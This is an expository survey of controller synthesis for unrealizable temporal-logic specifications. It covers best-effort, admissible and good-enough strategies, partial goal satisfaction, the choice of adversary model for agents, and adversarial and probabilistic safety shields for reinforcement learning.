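Even when no strategy can guarantee success, some strategies are better than others. Bloem and colleagues give the example $GF(o \wedge X i)$, where $o$ is an output and $i$ is an input. The formula could describe a robot that knocks on an operator's door ($o$) and must infinitely often get an answer ($i$) at the next step. The operator may never answer, so the specification is unrealizable and ordinary synthesis returns no controller. But a robot that keeps knocking is better than one that never knocks, because it succeeds if the operator always answers. This comparison needs no probabilities or assumptions about the operator.

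### Dominance

A system strategy $f$ dominates another strategy $g$ if two conditions hold:

- $f$ succeeds against every environment strategy against which $g$ succeeds.
- $f$ also succeeds against at least one environment strategy that defeats $g$.

A strategy is admissible, or best-effort, if no other strategy dominates it.

| What the robot does | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| never knocks | no | it fails with every operator |
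| knocks until the first refusal, then gives up | no | a robot that carries on knocking does at least as well and sometimes better |
| knocks at every step | yes | it can still succeed after any number of refusals |
| knocks at every second step | yes | the same |
| knocks once every million steps | yes | the same |

Constant knocking does not dominate knocking at every second step, because environment strategies can react to the outputs. For example, the operator might answer only after the robot has paused at least once, in which case constant knocking fails. Knocking at every second step fails if the operator answers only after two knocks in a row. If the operator's answers were a fixed sequence, constant knocking would succeed whenever any other strategy did.

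### Winning, possible and lost histories

To show that a strategy is admissible, one would seem to have to compare it with every other strategy. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, use a simpler test, which assigns one of three values to each finite history:

- **Win:** the system has a strategy that succeeds from here whatever the environment does.
- **Possible:** the system cannot force success, but some continuation satisfies the specification.
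- **Lose:** every continuation violates the specification.

A strategy also has a value at each history it can reach, depending on whether it succeeds from there against all environments, only some or none. The strategy is best-effort if and only if its value equals the history's value at each of these histories. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) had proved an equivalent result for games without environment assumptions.

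To see why the test works, suppose that $f$ falls short of the available value at a history $h$. Let $g$ be a strategy that follows $f$ except after $h$, where it switches to a strategy that attains this value. The two strategies behave the same on plays that do not pass through $h$. After $h$, either $g$ succeeds on every play while $f$ fails on some, or $g$ succeeds on some play while $f$ fails on all of them, so $g$ dominates $f$.

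Conversely, suppose that $f$ always attains the available value, but another strategy $g$ succeeds against some environment $e$ that defeats $f$. At the last history that the two plays have in common, $f$ and $g$ choose different moves. The value of this history must be "possible", because $f$ would have succeeded if it were "win", and $g$ could not have succeeded if it were "lose". There is then an environment that behaves like $e$ up to this history, lets $f$ succeed after $f$'s move, and defeats $g$ after $g$'s move. So $g$ does not dominate $f$.

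In the delivery robot's game, the hall has the value "win" because the robot can take the lift. A robot that goes from the hall to the door fails the test, because the operator may never open the door. The arbiter with cancellations can never force success, so its histories have at best the value "possible". An arbiter that grants at every second step also fails, because a grant right after a cancellation breaks a rule and makes success impossible. An arbiter that grants whenever its rules allow is best-effort.

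### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

The test also shows how to build a best-effort strategy. At a history with the value "win", the system switches to a winning strategy. At one with the value "possible", it picks a successful continuation and follows it as long as the environment does too. If the environment departs from it, the system repeats the procedure from the new history. At a lost history, the system can do anything. Aminof and colleagues trace the existence result to Dietmar Berwanger, who in 2007 began the study of dominance in games on graphs.

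If the specification is realizable, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning strategies. The value before the first move is "win", so every best-effort strategy must be winning. Every winning strategy is also best-effort, because no strategy can do better than succeed against all environments.

The best-effort criterion also doesn't distinguish between winning strategies. A controller that wins $A \to G$ by making the assumption $A$ false counts as best-effort for that formula.

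### Computing a best-effort strategy

For parity games, Faella gives a construction in three steps:

1. Compute the system's winning region and a memoryless winning strategy.
2. Inside this region, delete every system move that the strategy does not use.
3. Give the system control of all the states, solve the game again, and use the resulting strategy in the states that really belong to the system.

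The third step finds a plan that would succeed if the environment cooperated. The second step prevents this plan from replacing the winning strategy where one exists.

Suppose the delivery robot could also start in a yard, from which it can go to the door or into a shed with no exit. Neither move guarantees that the robot reaches the bay, so the yard is outside the winning region. If the robot also controlled the door, it could reach the bay that way, so the construction chooses the door over the shed. In the hall, the construction still chooses the lift.

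The resulting strategy is memoryless for parity, reachability and safety objectives. For other objectives, a best-effort strategy can require memory even if winning strategies do not. Suppose a robot has to collect two parcels and reaches a fork. One path certainly leads to one parcel, while the other leads to two, but only if someone opens a gate. To be best-effort, the robot must remember whether it already has a parcel, taking the certain path if it does and trying the gate if it doesn't.

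Solving the game a second time does not increase the asymptotic running time, because the second game has only one player and is no harder than the original. For LTL specifications, Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ordinary synthesis. It cannot be easier, since a best-effort strategy is winning whenever a winning strategy exists. An earlier approach, which expressed the problem in a logic for reasoning about strategies, gave only a quadruply exponential bound. For planning problems, *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports only a small overhead compared with computing winning strategies.

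### Best effort under an assumption

With an environment assumption $A$, dominance compares strategies only against environments that guarantee $A$. For a goal $\varphi$, the algorithm by Aminof and colleagues works on a product of three automata, for $\neg A$, $A \to \varphi$ and $A \wedge \varphi$. It solves one game to find where the system can win under the assumption and another to find where the environment can still guarantee $A$. Outside the system's winning region, it looks for a plan that satisfies both $A$ and $\varphi$ with the environment's cooperation. This plan can use only environment moves after which the environment can still guarantee $A$.

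A designer can restrict the environments in this way or put the assumption into the goal as $A \to \varphi$. The choice affects best-effort strategies but not winning strategies. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, who loads boxes at a spaceport and hopes for rescue before the port dismantles him. Under its rules, the port dismantles any droid that stops loading while boxes are waiting. Under the assumption that the port follows its rules, a best-effort strategy never stops loading too early.

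For the implication $A \to \varphi$, some best-effort strategies begin by loading nothing. They succeed against a port that breaks its rules by sparing an idle droid. The same port would dismantle a droid that had started loading when the ship left early, so no strategy that starts loading succeeds against it, and none dominates all the idle strategies. However, an idle droid is certain to fail in any port that follows the rules.

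If a best-effort strategy is compared with others only in environments that satisfy the assumption, it may do anything after a violation, because no environments remain for the comparison. The designer can prevent this by also requiring best effort without the assumption from then on.

### Assume-admissible synthesis

If the environment has its own objective, the system can rely on it not to play dominated strategies. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, require each player's strategy to meet two conditions:

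- It is admissible for the player's own objective.
- It achieves that objective against all admissible strategies of the other players.

In one of their games, player 1 needs the play to visit state $s_2$ infinitely often, and player 2 needs it to visit $s_1$ infinitely often. Player 1 moves from $s_1$ and can stay there, go to $s_2$ or enter a dead end. Player 2 moves from $s_2$ and can return to $s_1$ or enter the dead end. Neither player has a winning strategy, because the other can enter the dead end. But a player who does so also loses, so the move is inadmissible. If player 2 plays admissibly, it must therefore return to $s_1$, and player 1 can succeed by always going to $s_2$.

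A strategy for player 1 can avoid the dead end and still be inadmissible. If player 1 stays at $s_1$ forever, it never succeeds, even though success remains possible at every step. A strategy that keeps going to $s_2$ dominates the strategy of staying at $s_1$.

If every player uses a strategy that meets both conditions, all the objectives hold, because each strategy succeeds against the others. Any choice from one player's set of solutions works with any choice from another's, so separate teams can develop the components without agreeing on a combination of strategies.

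Brenguier and colleagues contrast this with equilibrium-based methods using the example of a scheduler that runs two tasks for a device driver. Task 1 must run one or three steps after a request for it, task 2 must run exactly three steps after, and the two must never run together. The driver must keep requesting both tasks but never repeat a request before the task has run. Assume-guarantee synthesis and some forms of rational synthesis accept a solution in which the scheduler follows a fixed timetable and threatens never to run another task if the driver departs from it, which would make an operating system useless with a different driver.

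Assume-admissible synthesis instead produces a scheduler that works with every admissible driver, which here means one that waits for its requests to be answered and then makes new ones. For example, if requests for both tasks arrive together, the scheduler runs task 1 after one step and task 2 after three. The scheduler is not guaranteed to work with a faulty driver that repeats its requests.

The second condition alone would not be enough, because a strategy could succeed against all admissible opponents and still be inadmissible, and the other players would then be wrong to rely on it. If the environment can guarantee its own objective, its admissible strategies are exactly those that guarantee it, and the method reduces to ordinary synthesis with that objective as an assumption.

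Deciding whether assume-admissible strategies exist takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives and is PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives, which specify exactly which sets of states may recur. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to games in which players move simultaneously.

### When success has a cost

So far, a strategy could only succeed or fail. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies games in which the system has to reach a target at the lowest total cost, and failure counts as infinite cost. In these games, one strategy dominates another if it never costs more and sometimes costs less. The routes below simplify the paper's example.

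| Route | Cost if the environment helps | Cost in the worst case | Winning? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| back road | 10 | 10 | yes | no |
| main road | 3 | 10 | yes | yes |
| shortcut | 1 | never arrives | no | yes |

The back road is a winning strategy, but the main road dominates it. The shortcut is admissible because no other route can cost as little as 1, even though the other two routes guarantee arrival and the shortcut does not. In a game without costs, a strategy that does not guarantee arrival is never admissible if another strategy does.

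Muvvala and colleagues consider the shortcut too optimistic for many robots. They therefore look for admissible winning strategies, which are admissible and guarantee arrival from every history where such a guarantee is possible. Here only the main road qualifies. Such strategies always exist, even if the system can't guarantee arrival from the start, because they only have to guarantee it where the system can win.

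One way to find an admissible strategy is to minimize the worst-case cost and then, among the strategies that achieve this minimum, minimize the cost with a helpful environment. At least one strategy of this kind is memoryless. An algorithm that finds all admissible strategies, however, has to consider histories, because a robot may reasonably try a risky move a few times before choosing a safe one. One such algorithm unfolds the game up to a fixed cost budget and takes polynomial time if the budget is constant.

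In one test, a robot arm had to build an arch while a person could keep moving the blocks back, so no strategy could guarantee success. Best-effort strategies that ignored costs could use either a box or a cylinder for the top, although moving the cylinder cost twice as much. The strategy that took costs into account used the box.

Dominance can also break ties in robust MDPs, where several policies may be equally good under the worst probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing one that no other policy dominates. If two routes take 40 minutes on average under the worst probabilities, and one is faster under all other probabilities, a commuter should take that one.

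### Goals in tiers

A designer may have several goals of increasing difficulty and want the system to achieve as many as it can. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) arranges such goals in tiers, where each goal implies all the easier ones. In the paper's example, a robot must clean Office D, should preferably clean Lab II as well, and ideally should clean Lab II first. The lab is behind security gates that the building manager may close at any time, which could lock the robot inside.

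| Plan | Clean Office D | Clean both | Clean Lab II first |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean the office and stay there | guaranteed | impossible | impossible |
| clean the office, then the lab if the gates are open | guaranteed | possible | impossible |
| clean the lab first | possible | possible | possible |

Best-effort synthesis for a single tier may return the wrong plan. For the lowest tier, it can return the plan that stays in the office, since that plan already wins. For either higher tier, it may send the robot to the lab first and risk leaving the office dirty.

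An adaptive strategy instead guarantees the highest tier it can at every history. Subject to that, it keeps open the highest further tier it could achieve if the environment cooperated. Here that means cleaning the office first and then trying the lab. If the gates are open when the robot finishes the office, it can guarantee both tasks, and from then on it must do so.

Adaptive strategies always exist, for the same reason that best-effort ones do. Computing one takes time quadratic in the number of tiers and still doubly exponential in the size of the formulas.

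With tiers, the system can never risk a guaranteed goal for a chance at a better one, however valuable. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) lets designers assign weights to the objectives and maximize their total value. One version maximizes only the value that the system can guarantee at the start. Another also responds to what the environment has done so far and always does at least as well.

### When every strategy is admissible

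Dominance does not favor any strategy over another for $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, which requires each output to equal the next input. However the system guesses the next input, some environment makes every guess correct by copying it. Every strategy therefore keeps success possible until its first wrong guess, after which no strategy can succeed. So every strategy is admissible, including one that guesses at random or always guesses the same value.

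Suppose that $r$ is true with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of everything else. A controller that always guesses "true" gets its first ten guesses right with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, while one that always guesses "false" does so with probability $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. Both are best-effort, because dominance depends only on whether some environment favours a strategy, not on how likely that environment is.

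Aminof and colleagues acknowledge that, without more information, a designer cannot rank two strategies if each succeeds against an environment where the other fails. An assumption can supply that information. If the designer assumes that $r$ is true at every step after the first, only controllers that guess "true" remain best-effort. But an LTL assumption can't express that $r$ is true 99% of the time, so the designer has to exclude the other 1% of inputs.

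Probabilities are a more natural way to choose between admissible strategies, but they should not replace dominance. A strategy that succeeds with probability one against a random opponent can fail against an adversary, as with the robot that waits at the door instead of taking the lift. In one of Faella's examples, the player must visit a state infinitely often, and every strategy has probability zero of doing so against a random opponent. The probabilities therefore give no reason to keep trying, but dominance still favours trying because a cooperative opponent would let the player succeed. A designer can require admissibility first and then use probabilities to break ties.

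The system can also learn about the environment as it runs. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) applies this idea to specifications with several recurring assumptions. In the paper's example, the system repeatedly shows heads or tails, and the environment then shows heads, shows tails or passes. The system must match each side infinitely often, assuming that the environment shows each side infinitely often. Every winning strategy eventually settles into showing one side until it gets a match and then switching to the other. If the environment stops showing heads, such a strategy ends up showing heads forever and gets no more matches, although it could still match tails.

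To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues compute a separate strategy in advance for each set of assumptions that might hold. Each strategy meets as many guarantees as it can under its assumptions while leaving the environment able to meet all of those assumptions. During operation, the system estimates from past visits which assumptions are recurring and chooses among the strategies at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. It eventually settles on the right strategy with probability one. In their benchmarks, this took a few hundred steps.

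The method requires an environment that meets its recurring assumptions whatever the system does, as long as the system leaves it able to meet them all. For any fixed system strategy, the gaps between the times the environment meets each assumption must also be bounded. An opponent who always shows the opposite side does not qualify. The method also needs goals that the system can still achieve after early mistakes. In the matching game, the system can lose hundreds of rounds while it learns and still match each side infinitely often, but a single wrong guess violates $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$.

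## Good-enough synthesis and partial satisfaction

The robot that knocks on the operator's door at every step and the one that rarely knocks are both best-effort. Good-enough synthesis is stricter and requires the controller to succeed on every input sequence that makes success possible. Of the two robots, only the one that knocks at every step meets this requirement.

### Succeeding whenever success is possible

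Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, call an input sequence $x$ hopeful if some output sequence $y$ satisfies $\varphi(x,y)$. A strategy $f$ is good-enough if it satisfies the specification on every hopeful input sequence:

$$\forall x\ \big(\exists y\,\varphi(x,y) \to \varphi(x,f(x))\big)$$

On every other sequence the strategy may do anything, since no output sequence would have been correct.

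*History-deterministic Timed Automata* (2023) uses the standard example of a coffee machine that needs its water refilled. The machine must make coffee whenever a user presses the button. This specification is unrealizable because users might never refill the water. A good-enough machine makes coffee as long as users refill it, and the designer does not have to write an assumption about refilling.

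A good-enough strategy may not exist. For $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, "the output now equals the next input", every input sequence is hopeful, so a good-enough strategy would have to be winning, and none exists. The same argument applies to every unrealizable specification that a system could satisfy if it knew all future inputs.

A specification that can be satisfied only with the environment's cooperation is not guaranteed to have a good-enough strategy either. For the arbiter with cancellations, an input sequence is hopeful exactly when every request coincides with or is followed by a step without a cancellation. This condition is the candidate assumption $\psi_3$. The client can still defeat every arbiter under $\psi_3$, so no good-enough strategy exists.

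Some specifications that seem to require foresight do have good-enough strategies. Almagor and Kupferman give the example

$$GF(q \wedge X p) \wedge GF(\neg q \wedge X\neg p)$$

where $p$ is the input and $q$ the output. The output must correctly predict a true input infinitely often and a false input infinitely often. An input sequence is hopeful if both values recur. The system succeeds on all these sequences by always outputting the opposite of the current input, because its prediction is then correct every time the input changes.

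Every good-enough strategy is also best-effort. If some continuation of a history satisfies the specification, its input sequence is hopeful, so a good-enough strategy succeeds on that sequence too. If the system can force success from the history, every continuation of the inputs is hopeful, so the strategy always succeeds. The converse is false, because the arbiter has a best-effort strategy but no good-enough one.

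### The built-in assumption

Good-enough synthesis is ordinary synthesis for the formula $(\exists y\,\varphi) \to \varphi$. It assumes that the input is hopeful, meaning that some output satisfies $\varphi$ together with that input. This is the strongest input-only assumption that excludes no play satisfying $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is still unrealizable under this assumption, then every input-only assumption that makes it realizable excludes some plays that satisfy $\varphi$.

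The assumption quantifies over output sequences, so translating it directly into an automaton would add an exponential to the complexity. Almagor and Kupferman avoid this by constructing a nondeterministic automaton of exponential size that recognizes the plays that violate $\varphi$ although their input is hopeful. Synthesis can use the complement of this automaton without first making it deterministic. Good-enough synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis.

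*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (Li, Turrini and colleagues, 2021) shows that the reduction fails for tasks that end. Its example is the goal $F i \wedge F o$, where $i$ is an input and $o$ an output. Suppose a system outputs $o$ at the first step only if $i$ is true then, and never outputs $o$ again. If $i$ is false at the first step, that one-step trace is not hopeful, so it satisfies the implication and the task counts as finished. But $i$ may become true later, and the system then misses a goal it could have reached. Li and colleagues correct this by judging hopefulness on the infinite input sequence. Their algorithm still builds its automata mostly from finite-trace automata, and it was orders of magnitude faster than translating the goal into LTL.

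Because hopefulness depends only on the inputs, the system cannot make a given input sequence hopeless, but it can influence which sequence the environment produces. Suppose the coffee machine has a lamp to show that it needs water, and users refill the machine only when the lamp is on. A machine that never lights the lamp can still be good-enough, since it makes coffee on every input sequence that includes the necessary refills. But its users never refill it, so it soon stops making coffee. A designer who wants the lamp to work has to specify its behavior separately.

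Another drawback is that the user does not know whether the specification is being met. Almagor and Kupferman add a monitor that raises a flag once every continuation of the inputs is hopeful, which means that a good-enough controller is certain to succeed. For the coffee machine, this could happen when someone connects it permanently to the water mains. The monitor raises a different flag once success has become impossible.

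A designer can also divide the specification into a strong part, which must hold in every environment, and a weak part, which must hold on every input sequence that is hopeful for it. The two parts can conflict, for example when the strong part forbids heating while the lid is open and the weak part requires coffee after every press. A sequence in which the button is pressed but the lid stays open is hopeful for the weak part taken alone, so no controller meets both requirements. The designer can avoid this conflict by requiring the weak part only on sequences where some output satisfies both parts.

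Good-enough synthesis also extends to specifications with degrees of satisfaction between 0 and 1, where the controller must achieve the highest value possible for each input sequence. In Almagor and Kupferman's example, a car should accelerate for two steps on a safe stretch of road and brake for two steps after detecting an obstacle. If a safe stretch begins one step after an obstacle appears, the car cannot do both fully, and the best possible value is 3/4. The car must achieve that value on such roads and 1 on roads without conflicts. If the designer sets a single threshold instead, lowering it can make the problem unsolvable, because more input sequences then count as hopeful, meaning that some output sequence reaches the threshold.

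### Dominant strategies and distributed systems

In 2011, Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced the closely related notion of a dominant strategy, which succeeds on every input sequence on which some other strategy succeeds. Dominance is stronger than admissibility, which only requires that no other strategy dominates the given one.

For a single system facing input sequences, the dominant strategies are exactly the good-enough ones:

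- Suppose $f$ is good-enough and another strategy $g$ succeeds on $x$. The outputs of $g$ show that $x$ is hopeful, so $f$ succeeds on $x$ too. Hence $f$ is dominant.
- Suppose $f$ is dominant and $x$ is hopeful, with correct answer $y$. The strategy that outputs $y$ whatever the inputs are succeeds on $x$, so $f$ must also succeed. Hence $f$ is good-enough.

Dominant strategies are useful for building distributed systems one process at a time. Synthesizing all the processes together is undecidable in general, and synthesizing a winning strategy for each process separately usually fails because each process depends on the others. A dominant strategy is allowed to fail on inputs that no strategy for that process could handle, and the other processes may never produce those inputs.

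For safety properties, dominant strategies for the separate processes combine into a dominant strategy for the whole system, which is winning if the whole specification is realizable. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) shows that this can fail for liveness properties, using an example in which two processes must each eventually send a message. A process that waits for the other's message before sending its own is dominant. If the other message arrives, the process sends its own and succeeds, and if it never arrives, no strategy could have succeeded. But if both processes use this strategy, they wait for each other forever and neither sends a message.

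An earlier remedy limits the number of steps without progress to some $n$. If $n$ is too small, every strategy exceeds the limit, so all count as dominant. Finkbeiner and Passing propose delay-dominance, which compares when strategies make progress. Their automaton stays in rejecting states until both messages have been sent. Each time a delay-dominant strategy leads to a rejecting state, every alternative must also lead to one at the same time or later. Suppose the other process sends its message at step $\ell$. The automaton is last in a rejecting state at step $\ell$ if the process has already sent its own message, but at step $\ell+1$ if the process waits, so waiting is not delay-dominant.

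Delay-dominant strategies can be composed for many liveness properties, provided that a strategy's failure to be delay-dominant can be detected from the automaton within finitely many steps. Some realizable specifications have no delay-dominant strategy for a given automaton, though Finkbeiner and Passing found that this is rare in practice. Synthesizing such strategies is still in 2EXPTIME.

### History-deterministic automata

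A nondeterministic automaton is history-deterministic if there is a way to choose each transition, using only the letters read so far, that produces an accepting run for every sequence the automaton accepts.

Finding a good-enough strategy is equivalent to resolving the choices of a nondeterministic automaton using only the inputs so far. Erasing the outputs from the transitions of a deterministic automaton for the specification gives a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the hopeful input sequences, those for which some output sequence satisfies the specification. Choosing a transition in this automaton amounts to choosing an output, so a good-enough strategy exists exactly when transitions can be chosen without knowing future inputs in a way that accepts every hopeful sequence. Conversely, resolving the choices of any nondeterministic automaton in this way becomes a good-enough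 synthesis problem if the system outputs the names of the transitions it chooses.

*The 2-Token Theorem* (Lehtinen and Prakash, 2025) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence with finitely many $b$'s or finitely many $c$'s. As a synthesis problem, it could describe a robot that moves between two rooms, each with an alarm, and must settle in one whose alarm has stopped for good. The robot cannot know which alarm will stop, but it can change rooms whenever the alarm in its current room rings. If at least one alarm eventually stops, the robot settles.

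History-determinism can be tested directly with a game in which Adam picks letters and Eve picks transitions. Eve wins if her run is accepting or the automaton does not accept Adam's sequence. Checking this condition involves making the automaton deterministic, which takes exponential time. In the 2-token game, Adam also builds two runs of his own, choosing their transitions after Eve chooses hers in each round. Eve wins if her run is accepting or both of Adam's are rejecting. This condition depends only on the three runs, so checking it does not require making the automaton deterministic.

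Bagnol and Kuperberg conjectured in 2018 that Eve wins the 2-token game exactly when a parity automaton is history-deterministic, and Lehtinen and Prakash proved it. Deciding whether a good-enough strategy exists for a deterministic parity automaton therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities and is in PSPACE in general. Checking history-determinism takes roughly $8^d m^3$ time for an automaton with $m$ transitions and priorities 0 to $d$. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (Prakash, 2025) shows that this check is NP-hard if the number of priorities is not fixed, so it is probably harder than solving a parity game. The theorem does not make good-enough synthesis from LTL formulas easier in the worst case, because constructing the deterministic automaton already takes doubly exponential time.

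### Achieving some of the goals

On a hopeless input sequence, a good-enough controller may fail every goal, including those it could still achieve. A designer can avoid this by listing the goals separately. In their 2020 work on maximum realizability, Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu divide a specification into hard requirements, which must always hold, and soft safety requirements, which the controller may violate temporarily. For example, if the soft requirement $G\psi$ cannot be met, $\psi$ may still hold from some point on ($FG\psi$) or infinitely often ($GF\psi$).

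*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* gives every goal a weight and defines three ways to maximize the total. Suppose a robot has parcels for rooms A, B and C, all equally important. A corridor leads only to room A. A lift stops at one of four landings, which the operator chooses:

| Landing | Rooms the robot can visit |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | B and C |
| 3 | A and C |
| 4 | A and B, or all three by a longer route |

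Max-guarantee synthesis chooses a fixed set of goals that the robot can guarantee from the start. It sends the robot down the corridor, where it is certain to reach room A. If the robot took the lift, the operator could keep it out of any particular room. Max-observation synthesis maximizes the total value in the worst case without fixing the goals in advance. It sends the robot to the lift, which guarantees two deliveries. At landing 4, the robot may still take the shorter route, because two deliveries are all it could guarantee at the start. Incremental max-observation synthesis maximizes the guaranteed value again after every history, so the robot takes the longer route and makes all three deliveries.

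Guaranteeing delivery to a particular room matters if its occupant has to plan around it. If only the number of deliveries matters, the lift is better. A designer can combine the two criteria, for instance by requiring delivery to room A and then maximizing the total.

The algorithms build one automaton that tracks all the goals. For max-guarantee, they try sets of goals in order of decreasing value until they find one the system can guarantee, which may require solving $2^n$ games for $n$ goals. For incremental max-observation, the algorithm first finds the states from which the system can guarantee the highest value, then adds them to the target for the next value down. It considers each move only once, so the running time is linear in the size of the combined automaton.

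The team tested its methods on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the reactive synthesis competition, each with between 2 and 50 goals. With five minutes per problem on a laptop, max-guarantee solved 1,060, and the three max-observation algorithms solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation was slow when many combinations of goals had enough value. For example, there are 4,845 ways to choose 16 goals out of 20. It guaranteed a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases. But the goals in each specification were meant to hold together, so the results are better evidence of the methods' speed than of their usefulness to designers with separate goals.

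A system can also receive new goals while it is running. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) check whether the system can achieve a new goal together with what remains of the old one. If it cannot, their method does not determine which goal to drop. Weighting the goals would be one way to decide.

### Choosing a kind of strategy

If a specification is realizable, its winning, good-enough and best-effort strategies are the same. If it is not, a designer can look for a good-enough strategy first, then a best-effort one if none exists. Partial satisfaction requires the designer to divide the specification into goals. All four problems are 2EXPTIME-complete when the specification is a temporal-logic formula, so the table gives their complexity once deterministic automata are available. These are parity automata for winning, good-enough and best-effort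 strategies, and finite-trace automata for partial satisfaction.

| Strategy | Does one always exist? | What it promises | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | no | success on every input sequence | quasi-polynomial |
| Good-enough | no | success on every input sequence that has a correct answer | polynomial for a fixed number of priorities; NP-hard and in PSPACE in general |
| Best-effort | yes | success wherever the system can force it; elsewhere, no other strategy dominates it | quasi-polynomial |
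| Partial | yes, but it may achieve no goals | the most valuable set of goals, or the highest total value, that the system can guarantee | linear in the combined automaton for max-observation; up to $2^n$ games for max-guarantee |

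## How strong an adversary a guarantee for an agent should assume

The designer of an agent, such as a learning robot or a language model that books travel, has to decide which environments the agent's guarantee should cover. The argument for covering every environment has three premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

Nobody can list in advance all the conditions that an agent will meet, and a guarantee limited to listed conditions does not apply in the others. This is a reason to assume an unrestricted adversary, which can choose any sequence of the inputs in the model. The guarantee still does not cover inputs that the model lacks, and a designer who cannot list all the conditions cannot model them all either. For example, a warehouse robot might be safe however people and carts move, yet crash when a leaking roof makes the floor slippery, because its model has no variable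 for friction.

A guarantee against all environments covers whichever one the agent meets, but such a guarantee often does not exist. If other drivers may do anything, no strategy can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because another driver can hit it even while it is parked.

The remaining premise is that intelligent opponents look for the worst case. If one input sequence in a billion makes an agent fail, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. However, most of an agent's surroundings are not trying to defeat it, and an agent that treats them as opponents becomes overly cautious. For example, a self-driving car would never join a motorway if it waited until no other driver could possibly hit it.

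### Shields against adversaries and against chance

Shields give a concrete example of this choice. A shield restricts the actions of an agent that is too complex to verify, often one trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes shields by the guarantees they provide and the world models they use.

The classical shield is designed for an adversarial environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build it from a safety specification and an abstraction, a coarse finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. They combine the two into a game and compute the system's winning region. The shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to be in this region. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the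 agent's choice if it is unsafe.

In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry, and learns which water levels keep energy use lowest. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because 6 litres could enter in three seconds while none flows out. This restriction applies even if the actual inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second.

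This shield guarantees safety during and after training, and it blocks an action only if an environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, such as draining 2 litres per second through a leak, this counts as a win for the system in the game, so the shield guarantees nothing in that case.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, assume known chances instead, partly because complete safety is often unachievable. They observe how the other robots or vehicles move and turn the frequencies into probabilities, which gives a Markov decision process. For each action $a$, they compute $\mathrm{val}(a)$, the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. The shield permits $a$ if

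$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(a) \leq \min_{a'} \mathrm{val}(a')$$

It permits only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$, actions with up to twice the lowest available risk when $\delta = 0.5$, and all actions when $\delta = 0$.

If some action has no risk, the probabilistic shield blocks every risky action for any positive $\delta$. A violation of a safety property takes only finitely many steps, so in a finite model every possible violation has positive probability. The two shields therefore block the same actions wherever complete safety is achievable, provided their models allow the same moves. Where it is not achievable, the classical shield has no winning strategy, but the probabilistic shield still blocks the most dangerous actions.

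The probabilistic shield always allows the agent to follow a safest policy, but it does not limit the total risk to $1/\delta$ times the minimum. Suppose a robot must make ten crossings, each with a 1% risk of collision if it crosses slowly and 5% if it crosses fast. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield calculates the risk of each choice as if all later crossings will be slow, so it permits fast crossings for the first seven and blocks them only for the last three. A robot that crosses fast whenever the shield permits it has a total risk of about 32%, compared with 10% for one that always crosses slowly.

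The probabilities can also be wrong if the observations are incomplete. If a rival robot never took a certain route while Jansen's team was watching, the model gives that route probability zero. If the robot later changes its behaviour and takes that route, it can cause a collision that the shield treated as impossible.

### Repairing a shield's assumptions

Both kinds of shield normally keep the model they start with. RepairRL, introduced in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), changes it during operation. Its shield comes from a GR(1) specification. When a checker detects a violation of the safety assumptions, RepairRL pauses the agent and repairs the specification much like the method of Georgescu and colleagues, weakening the assumptions first and the guarantees only if necessary. Spectra then computes the new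 winning region, which becomes the new shield.

Because the winning region comes from the whole GR(1) game, the shield also blocks actions that would make a recurring goal impossible to guarantee. It does not make the agent pursue the goal, so a robot that can always reach its charger may postpone charging forever. The region can also include states from which the system can win only by falsifying an assumption.

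RepairRL was tested on the mine pump, whose original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The agents trained under this assumption and then operated in a mine where it was sometimes false. The repair requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Rewards were negative because they consisted of penalties and deductions for energy use, so numbers closer to zero are better.

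| Controller | Average reward after deployment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| learning agent, fixed shield for both pump rules | −747 | 0% |
| learning agent, RepairRL | −765 | 100% |

RepairRL thus complied as well as the repaired controller at a much lower cost. But success here means satisfying the repaired guarantees, and the repair had already removed the requirement to pump when methane is present.

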